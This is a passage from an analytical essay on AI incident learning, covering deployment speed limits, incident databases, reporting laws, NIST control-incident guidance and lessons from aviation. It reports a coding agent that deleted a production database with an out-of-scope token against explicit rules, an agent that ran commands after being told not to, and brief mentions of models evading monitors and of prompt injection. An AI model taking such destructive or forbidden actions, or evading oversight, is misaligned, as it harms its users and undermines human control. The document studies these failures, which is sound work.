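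Waiting has another drawback if the danger is already present. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development and weighs the hazard people face while waiting to learn against the hazard the lessons later remove. For example, a hospital that already runs faulty software gains no safety by waiting a year to examine it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

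People learn about a technology both from wide use and from the passage of time, and some harms take both to find. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a large trial lasting a month nor a tiny one lasting a decade would reveal it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model evidence as depending on how far a firm has scaled a technology and how much time has passed, and they allow the two together to reveal more than either could alone.

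Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that chooses how far to scale and can't scale back. Its interests differ from society's, perhaps because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator can use taxes, prohibitions or both. They find that she should set an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on scale that she raises or leaves in place as evidence comes in. The firm is free to choose its scale up to that ceiling.

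A regulator might allow intensive-care software in up to 5% of wards in the first year. If the year passes without a serious incident, she might raise the limit to 15%. If patients die and nobody can explain why, she would keep it at 5% until investigators find the cause. Hospitals could still adopt the software more slowly than the limit allows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo claim that this policy is *robust*, meaning that it gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the firm's private information and appetite for risk, within the range the model allows. At worst, the regulator does as well as if she steered the technology herself with the information she has. A better-informed firm may choose to stay below the ceiling, which benefits society because society is less willing to gamble than the firm.

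The policy is also *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator never has reason to abandon it midway. Whatever the firm has done so far, no replacement policy would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. A policy that paid firms to scale up towards the ceiling would not be time-consistent, because partway through the regulator would do better to stop the payments and let nervous firms halt early. When there are finitely many possible levels of scale, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with both properties.

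The model gives reasonable theoretical support to cautious companies that raise an agent's payment limit after each quarter without an incident. It also gives another reason to go slowly, because a slower rollout leaves more time to reduce the harm itself through safety research or new laws. When Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, a speed limit remains the best policy.

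But "robust" refers to the regulator's uncertainty about the firm, not to her own mistakes. She has to know how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much a quiet year should reassure her. If she overrates quiet years, she will raise the ceiling too quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set the ceiling and who should enforce it to democratic deliberation. The scale in their model can mean development as well as deployment, so a ceiling on deployment alone would be a weaker policy if developers continued to build more capable systems.

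### How much a quiet record proves

Some of the answer to how far a quiet year should reassure anyone is arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a fault that strikes independently once in a million runs. The chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 runs is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. More than nine times out of ten, the company would finish its trial with a perfect record and the fault still in place. It would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

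The company has to estimate the fault rate from its record. After 100,000 runs without a fault, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 100,000. This is the same rule of thumb applied earlier to the 2,000 perfect invoices. At that rate, a billion runs across companies would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

For common faults, the chance of discovery rises steeply with use and then flattens. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs is almost certain to appear within 10,000, and the company doesn't need a million more runs to know it exists. Society therefore loses little learning about common faults if only 1% of firms adopt. For very rare faults, Gans's assumption is reasonable, because the chance of discovery is nearly proportional to the number of runs. Cutting use by 90% then cuts the chance of an early discovery by almost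 as much.

Companies find common faults quickly at almost any pace of adoption, so the rare faults are often the ones that matter for premise 1. Slow adoption is therefore worst at revealing the failures that small trials tend to miss.

Companies also learn less from real trials than the formulas imply, because a sample gathered under one set of conditions is a poor basis for forecasting rare behaviour under another. A cautious wholesaler starts its agent on simple invoices from familiar suppliers, so 100,000 runs without an error reveal little about how it will handle foreign credit notes or the rush at the end of the financial year. A fault that affects one in a million ordinary invoices could affect every invoice from a fraudster who learns how to trigger it.

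Companies could pool evidence from their runs, but each has a reason to let the others go first. Gans argues similarly that countries tend to produce too little of this learning because everyone can learn from one country's adoption. A firm that waits for its competitors to find the faults is also adopting slowly, but it contributes no evidence.

### Slow and bounded are different policies

A company can reduce the losses from an undiscovered fault by running the system less often or by limiting the damage the fault does each time. If the system runs $n$ times and the fault strikes at a rate of $p$ per run, losing $L$ each time, the expected loss is $npL$ and the chance of discovering the fault is $1-(1-p)^n$. Halving either $n$ or $L$ halves the expected loss, but halving $n$ also makes discovery less likely. Halving $L$ leaves the chance of discovery unchanged, provided that the fault can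 still be noticed.

Take a fault that makes the wholesalers' agent overpay once in 100,000 invoices, by €100,000 if nothing stops it. A payment limit would cap the loss at €5,000. Four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Invoices | Loss per fault | Expected loss | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use, no limit | 1,000,000 | €100,000 | €1,000,000 | over 99.9% |
| Wide use, with limit | 1,000,000 | €5,000 | €50,000 | over 99.9% |
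| Slow use, no limit | 50,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 | 39% |
| Slow use, with limit | 50,000 | €5,000 | €2,500 | 39% |

Wide use with a limit has the same expected loss as slow use without one, but the wholesalers almost certainly find the fault with wide use and more often miss it with slow use. Premise 1 therefore depends mostly on bounded deployment, which keeps failures small and, by reducing the expected loss from wide use, also helps them come early.

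Gans seems to favour something similar in practice. His commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the regulator decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox, and after a test either releases or withdraws it.

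Limits on an AI agent help a company learn only if the company can still see how the agent behaves. When the wholesaler's agent drafts a payment and a clerk approves it, the agent's misreadings of bills still show up in its drafts. But the agent can't change a supplier's bank details, so the wholesaler will learn nothing from years of clean invoices about how the agent would handle such changes. The wholesaler could instead let the agent propose them and have a clerk check each one, which would take some of the clerk's time.

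Gans's example can give a rough estimate of how much lost evidence matters. Suppose limits in the first period cut the damage from 4 to 1 and the benefit from 1 to 0.5, and the planner lifts them in the second period if she sees no harm. If the limits hide none of the harms that would have surfaced at full adoption, the expected value rises from 0.43 to 0.83. If they hide half of those harms, it is only 0.425, slightly below the value without limits. The limits then bring no overall gain, even though they prevent three quarters of the first-period damage, because the planner too often lifts them from a harmful system.

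The lessons of a small trial may also fail to carry over to a large deployment. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), a venture investor, models how companies should time their AI spending and finds that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the small start builds skills that transfer to the full system. He is concerned with firms' profits, but the condition applies equally to safety. A pilot run by six enthusiasts, who check everything because the project is theirs, does little to prepare a company for two hundred tired people using the same tool.

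Limits can also keep adoption reversible. In Gans's example, the ability to withdraw changes the value of full adoption from −0.38 to 0.43. A wholesaler that keeps its clerk in practice can switch the agent off and process invoices by hand. If it has dismissed everyone who knew the old procedure, going back will take months, however quickly it discovers the fault. Some adoption is hard to undo whatever individual organisations do. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to roll back language models even after it became clear that they harmed students' learning. Slower adoption has separate value for such uses, because restricting an AI system's permissions won't make them easy to withdraw.

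Slower adoption gives organisations more experience at each stage of a rollout. Suppose companies increase their use of an agent steadily from zero to 10 million runs a month. If they take ten months, they complete 50 million runs before reaching full scale. If they take fifty months, they complete 250 million and have more time to fix the problems they find. A regulator who wants as much evidence as possible before full scale should therefore prefer the slow rollout.

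The fast rollout comes out ahead if both are compared on the same date. After ten months, it has produced 50 million runs and the slow one only 10 million, so if something dangerous is due in month eleven, the companies that hurried have five times as much evidence. The slow rollout's 250 million runs over fifty months are also weaker evidence than the total suggests, because developers would probably replace the model behind the agent several times in that period, and clean runs on an old model are weaker evidence about a new one. By the end, a company might have four years of records but only a few months of experience with the model it was about to rely on.

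## How enterprise failures are noticed, recorded and reported

Millions of agent runs provide little evidence if nobody notices the failures among them, or if the firms that do notice don't report them. Premise 2 is that people do notice failures, trace them to AI and record them. The information usually starts with one employee. It then has to reach her firm, the software's vendor, and finally a regulator or public database where it can be compared with other cases, and everyone along that route has some reason to withhold it.

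### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live copy those firms relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* that the post drew more than 6.8 million views within a week.

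The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that, it used a token, which works like a password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also allowed deletions. A single command wiped the production volume in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars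 and emails.

This failure was impossible to miss, and tracing it to the AI was nearly as easy because Crane had the command the agent had sent. When he asked the agent why it had done it, it listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence, but it is weak evidence because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The command and the token are much better evidence.

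Railway confirms the deletion but disputes some of Crane's other claims. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access to everything. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Crane also concluded that the backups were gone, but Railway kept separate disaster copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway recovered the database, and Leib reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

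Railway learned the most useful lesson. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by software took effect immediately. Within days, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions sent by software and also delayed the deletion of backups. This is a very good example of a small failure leading to better practice, because the changes protect customers with no connection to PocketOS from careless people as well as careless agents.

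Still, the lesson spread because of Crane's circumstances. He believed that the data was lost, and public pressure was almost his only way to get help. Within ten minutes of discovering the loss, he wrote to Railway's chief executive on X. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. A large company would more likely have called its account manager and settled under a confidentiality clause.

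Even so, much remained private. Neither account includes the agent's full session log, so outsiders can't see what it tried before the deletion. Abdelwahab doesn't say how many other customers had lost volumes the same way or had left account-wide tokens in ordinary files, and only Railway could count them. Crane put off the question of how far Anthropic's model was to blame. He had already contacted lawyers by the time he posted, and lawyers tend to advise their clients to say less.

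### Failures that are harder to see

Whether anyone notices an enterprise AI failure can depend on luck. In 2025 the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte reviewed a welfare compliance system for a government department, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report, which the department published, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field, spotted the false references and alerted journalists. Deloitte then issued a corrected version and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, it disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool but didn't say that the tool had caused the errors.

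The department that paid for the review missed the errors. An outsider found them because he happened to know which works existed, and he suspected AI because invented references are a well-known fault of language models. If the tool had misstated a percentage, readers would probably have taken it for a human error or never noticed. Deloitte had the drafts and knew how its staff had worked, but it also had a fee and a reputation to protect.

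Employees have similar reasons for silence. Someone who reports that a chatbot put a wrong figure in a letter to a client must admit that she didn't check it, and perhaps that she wasn't supposed to use a chatbot. Most of the small businesses that Goldman Sachs surveyed have no AI policy, and in such a firm she may not know whom to tell. The wholesaler's clerk has less reason to stay silent, since rejecting bad drafts is part of her job. But unless the software prompts her for a reason, the firm learns only that she rejected the draft.

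Tracing a failure also requires evidence saved beforehand. An AI system may respond differently to the same input the second time, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident. Participants raised this difficulty at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Some of the evidence may also be outside the company's control. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* gives the example of an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. If the owner later changes the page, investigators can no longer see the version the agent read.

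Few firms have good tools for noticing, recording or reporting AI failures. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, the obstacles include logs scattered across systems, a shortage of specialists and few ways to share information about incidents. Gradual decline in an AI system's performance is also hard to detect, and no single bad output reveals it.

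### Vendors and the comparison of cases

Vendors are in the best position to compare cases because they see many customers at once, and they may recognize a pattern in a fault that looks like bad luck to one customer. But they also have the strongest commercial reason to fix faults quietly. In the PocketOS case, the evidence was divided among Cursor (which supplied the agent), Anthropic (the model) and Railway (the storage), and each could regard the others' products as the cause. Workshop participants asked for contracts that specify who must notify whom.

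Customers can try to make the comparison themselves. Crane's post lists earlier cases where Cursor's agent acted against its user's wishes. In one from December 2025, a user told the agent to run nothing, and it acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's staff publicly admitted a critical bug. So the warning was available four months before PocketOS lost its database, but the reports were scattered across a forum, social media and the press, and PocketOS was still relying on written rules to restrain the agent.

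Even if a regulator receives every incident report on time, other firms may learn nothing from them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides from the May workshop, distinguishes incident *reporting*, which means notifying a designated government body, from information *sharing*, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to learn collectively. The SC Media commentary proposes a common format and a place where companies can share cases anonymously, as aviation has had for decades.

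### What the public databases contain

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors group the reports, which are mostly press articles, under numbered incidents. The PocketOS database deletion is incident 1469, and its entry on AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists three reports. The entry uses the word "reportedly" and gives the right date, but one of the articles filed under it, AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday.

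The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Software scans the news for incidents, and AI writes the summaries and classifies the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still listed "significant data loss" among the consequences in late November, nearly seven months after Crane and Railway had said the data was back. The entry also puts PocketOS under real estate, presumably because the news stories mentioned rentals. These errors matter little for one well-known case, but they suggest that researchers should be cautious about the totals by industry or harm, which depend on thousands of such classifications that perhaps nobody has checked.

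Even perfect entries wouldn't give a failure rate. If AI systems complete $N$ runs in a year, fail in a share $p$ of them, and a share $r$ of the failures reaches a database, the expected number of entries is

$$E = N\,p\,r$$

Only $E$, the number of recorded failures, is visible. Suppose that in one year agents complete a million runs, fail once in 10,000, and 5% of the failures are recorded. The database gains 5 entries. The next year there are four million runs, the failure rate has halved, and 10% of failures are recorded because journalists are more interested. The database gains 20 entries, four times as many as the year before, even though the agents fail half as often.

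The share of failures that gets recorded also depends on the kind of failure. An AI system that deletes a database and then produces a dramatic "confession" is very likely to be entered in an incident database. A draft that an invoice clerk rejects almost never is, and the same is true of a skewed hiring tool, because the applicants never learn why they heard nothing. Incident databases are useful for finding out that a kind of failure is possible and for locating the original accounts. They are a poor guide to which kinds are common, or whether AI is becoming safer, because their counts mostly reflect news coverage.

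### Who has to report

Legal duties to report failures could fill some of the gaps, since they don't depend on a founder's willingness to disclose something embarrassing. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States place most of the burden on developers.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider; the organisation using the system must tell the provider and the authority | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
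| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State office that oversees the law | Within 72 hours |

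The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are the ones that apply to ordinary companies. They cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and an employer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authority. But the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses like these and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the duties take effect, European regulators will learn of such failures mainly through older laws. Data-protection law, for instance, requires companies to report the accidental destruction of personal data within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. Because that report is about the data, the company may say little about the AI.

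The EU's duty on general-purpose models already applies. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes it as the main exception to a general lack of binding rules on evaluation and early warning, but notes that tools a developer builds purely for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

SB 53 sets a high bar for critical safety incidents. They include a frontier model escaping control and injuring someone, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leading to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. The last needs no injury, so it could cover a true warning shot. Deleting a car-rental software company's database falls far below the bar. Anyone may report an incident to California, but a company that only uses the model has no duty to.

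Under these laws, PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had nothing to report. The answer would have been much the same in Europe, because a coding agent isn't on the EU's high-risk list. A 2022 American law on critical infrastructure may eventually require some enterprise users to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The final rule was still awaiting White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), and nobody outside government yet knows exactly whom it will cover. A Senate bill would impose the same deadline on large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

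### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on agents that exceed their authority. The guidance uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI because an executive order tells federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

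The guidance defines a *control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and they serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An occurrence can be a control incident even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A *near-miss* is an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

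Here the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery.

If the wholesaler's invoice agent misreads a bill and drafts too large a payment, that is an error within its assigned task and no control has failed. The same is true of the weekend of double payments, because each payment was within the agent's limit. If the agent finds a colleague's password and uses it to raise its own limit, that is a control incident even if every later payment is correct. If a fraudster hides text in an invoice that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the guidance treats the change as instructed by the fraudster, so it falls outside the definition of a control incident.

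The PocketOS incident seems to meet the definition of a control incident. The agent had a task in staging, used a credential it should not have used, and broke a rule against destructive commands. A single definition can therefore cover accidents at both a small firm and a laboratory, which would make them easier to compare. But a database of control incidents would omit most failures in enterprise use, since most of them come from incompetence by agents acting within their permissions.

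The ten practices run from preparation to reporting. The agencies advise organisations to apply least privilege to an agent, restrict its network connections to an approved list and make sure they can stop it quickly. Organisations should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", a description that fits an agent finding a forgotten token. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later practices, which cover monitoring, evidence and recovery. Organisations should keep logs that the agent can't alter, including attempted actions that the system refused. Before restarting, they should check that the new safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

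One piece of advice applies only to developers. If an incident happens during training, the recovery must not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Training a model on the occasions when monitors caught it may teach it to avoid the monitors.

The agencies ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems were affected, meet their legal duties, and then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. They recommend that reports concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, and that they be published as early as feasible, where appropriate. If many organisations did this, it would provide much of what premise 2 requires, because public databases almost never include near-misses. But as Mehta points out, neither NIST's AI centre nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls American technology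 exports, has authority to demand such reports. Companies that expect a lawsuit will be reluctant to volunteer them.

The guidance also has a narrow audience. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it "may also apply to deployers". In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the outside organisations that laboratory agents broke into during 2026 weren't training or evaluating anything. Some of them waited a long time to be told, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach. He also objects that the guidance's list of layers to monitor omits identities and access tokens, through which a deployed agent does most of its work. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but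 the PocketOS case supports his point about tokens. The guidance does tell organisations to limit access beforehand and to revoke stolen credentials afterwards, but in between, a company monitoring only the model and the network could easily miss unusual use of a valid token.

NIST has promised more work on enterprise failures. Its report on the May workshop, announced on 2 November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists plans to update its main incident-response guide and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. One option is a separate part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That part would cover the misread invoices and false references that the October definition leaves out.

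### Sandboxes

A regulator can also observe failures directly instead of relying on reports. In a regulatory sandbox, as the term is used in law, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some relief from penalties. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the term more broadly.) The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can halt the tests if serious risks appear. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

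Sandboxes change the incentives for reporting, the step where they are usually worst. A vendor in a sandbox has less to fear from revealing a fault, and the regulator sees the evidence before lawyers and press officers have worked on it. Epic's sepsis tool is the kind of product that would benefit. A supervised trial with even thirty septic patients would almost certainly have exposed its faults, and a regulator who had watched it fail would know to ask the next vendor what its training data contained.

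Like other small trials, sandboxes will miss most rare faults. A company that volunteers for supervision is probably more careful than average, and its staff are likely to check the system's work more closely while a regulator watches. Other companies may not learn the results, because the authority publishes its exit report only if both it and the company agree. Authorities also report each year on incidents and lessons, which should help if the reports are detailed enough for engineers to use.

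A regulatory sandbox would not have caught the failure at PocketOS. Cursor's coding agent might have passed a supervised trial, and Railway's deletion command had worked as designed for years. The failure required both products and a token that one customer had left in a file, and a regulator testing Cursor would have had no reason to include such a file in the test.

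## What other industries show about learning from small failures

Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway changed how its systems handle deletions. Premise 3 requires companies to make such changes routinely, even when no angry founder is complaining on X, and it requires regulators to learn too. Airlines, railroads and rocket makers have recorded their failures for decades, so researchers can check whether organisations fail less often after a failure.

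### Airlines, railroads and rockets

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers 310 American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Together they had 1,346 accidents and incidents. Under the federal definitions, an accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. The sample therefore includes many small failures.

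The researchers wanted to know whether an airline learns more from failures with many different causes or from repeated failures of one kind. Two coders read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured the variety of causes with the index

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{23}p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. If it had one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error, it would score 1.10. For each airline they combined the previous three years, giving recent events more weight, and compared the result with the airline's current rate of accidents and incidents.

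Airlines with more varied failures had fewer failures afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1. The same increase in variety within single events was associated with about 0.9 fewer. The number of past events mattered much less, and its effect faded after controlling for variety across events.

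An airline executive described how this might work. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing his plane, and it crashed. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. Each event alone looked like one person's carelessness. Because the two events were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common and found a culture that put on-time departure first.

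The finding raises a concern about bounded deployment. A company that confines its agent to invoices will keep seeing the same few errors, and airlines learned little from repetition. Their experience with one type of cause reduced later causes of that type only in accidents with a single cause. The wholesaler will probably learn to catch misread commas, but it may never ask why it trusted a vendor's test results.

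For the largest carriers, however, variety in their own failures made no difference, and they seem to have learned from the whole industry's experience. They also had much less room to improve, averaging 1.2 events per 100,000 departures. Haunschild and Sullivan found that varied accidents were associated with fewer accidents, and varied incidents with fewer incidents, but they did not test whether varied *incidents* led to fewer *accidents*.

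Railroads also learned from one another. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007). A railroad whose accident rate was close to the level it aimed for learned mostly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below that level, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads’.

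Dahlin and Baum (2025) later returned to the same industry and period in *My Accident or Yours?* and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. The lessons reached them through recommendations from outside agencies that had investigated particular accidents, and through regulations based on patterns across the whole system. They conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". If this holds for AI, a firm that quietly fixes its own invoice agent will learn less from that failure than it could from failures at other firms.

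Rocket launches allow a cleaner comparison, because a launch usually either works or fails. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 launches by nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to the summary in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Their logistic regression found that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. Organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If the loss continues at the same rate, half the knowledge from failures is gone after about six years.

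### Whether the learning is real

All three of the older studies may overstate how much organisations learn. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list them among the papers that use similar statistical models, and they show that the standard version of the model finds learning where there is none. It estimates

$$F_t=\alpha+\beta_1S_{t-1}+\beta_2D_{t-1}+e_t$$

where $F_t$ is 1 if attempt $t$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, $S$ and $D$ are the numbers of earlier successes and failures, and $e_t$ is random error. A negative $\beta_2$ looks like learning from failure.

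Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. The model nevertheless produced a statistically significant estimate that each failure cut the chance of another by three percentage points. The cause is partly mechanical. Between one failure and the next, the count of past failures stays the same while successes accumulate, and the stretch by definition ends in a failure. The model therefore associates failure with a long run of successes, and wrongly estimates that past failures prevent new ones.

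Bennett and Snyder then looked at real data on more than 111,000 American liver transplants. With the standard model, hospitals again appeared to learn from patients' deaths. But when they assigned deaths at random in a comparable sample, the apparent learning was twice as strong. Their preferred test was whether a death affected the next few operations, and it showed no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient was more likely to die within a day of surgery when the previous patient had.

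As Bennett and Snyder say, this doesn't refute the earlier studies, because each differs somewhat from the standard model. The launch study seems the most vulnerable to their criticism, since it counts cumulative successes and failures directly. The airline study seems less vulnerable, because its main result concerns the variety of causes and its three-year window resembles the remedy they recommend. Their own test also has a weakness, because if a hospital rewrites its procedures a year after a death, the effect would not show up in its next ten transplants.

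Still, fieldwork is consistent with Bennett and Snyder's transplant results. They quote research by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who watched nurses at work and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. Edmondson also asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that they treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy, which discourages people from reporting failures.

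### Why small events are useful in aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because of an ambiguous approach procedure and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

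The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States report their own mistakes. NASA runs the system and removes names before passing anything on. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation they report within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who drifts off his assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it. Without similar protection, an office worker who lets a chatbot's error into a client's letter has a reason to keep quiet.

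The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious events. It is independent of the FAA and can criticise it, which matters because a regulator's decisions are sometimes among the causes. The board publishes its findings, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them, and an airline that ignores such an order can't legally fly the affected aircraft.

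Even so, aviation sometimes misses an obvious warning. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it, and they landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out much of what had happened. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, the fault recurred, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the model keep flying until a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 more.

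### Near misses that reassure

The Lion Air aircraft returned to service because it had landed. Similarly, NASA barely investigated when the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during its 2002 launch but completed its mission. Foam struck Columbia at its launch in January 2003, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business. Madsen and Desai attribute the difference in response to how NASA classified the flights, one as a success and the other as a failure.

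Their research also suggests that organisations learn little from near misses and small failures, which weakens premise 3 because it relies on such learning. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises managers to analyse small failures rather than wait for big ones. The advice is sensible, but the launch organisations mostly didn't follow it.

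Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's experiments, published in 2008, help explain why. In one, participants judged the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions. Some read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and a third group that it succeeded only because luck kept a flaw from ruining it. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who knew that the rover had come through similar weather before were more willing to take the risk. They had the same information about the odds as everyone else, but the danger felt smaller to them.

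A near miss can be good evidence when nobody knows the odds, so relaxing after one is not always a mistake. Whether it is depends on what prevented the harm. If the clerk rejects a €125,000 draft because she checks every payment, the safeguard worked. If she rejects it because she happens to know the supplier, the firm was lucky and should worry more than before. Dillon and Tinsley later found that people respond differently to the same event if its description stresses how close the disaster came. A log that records only "draft rejected" omits why the clerk rejected it and how close the firm came to paying.

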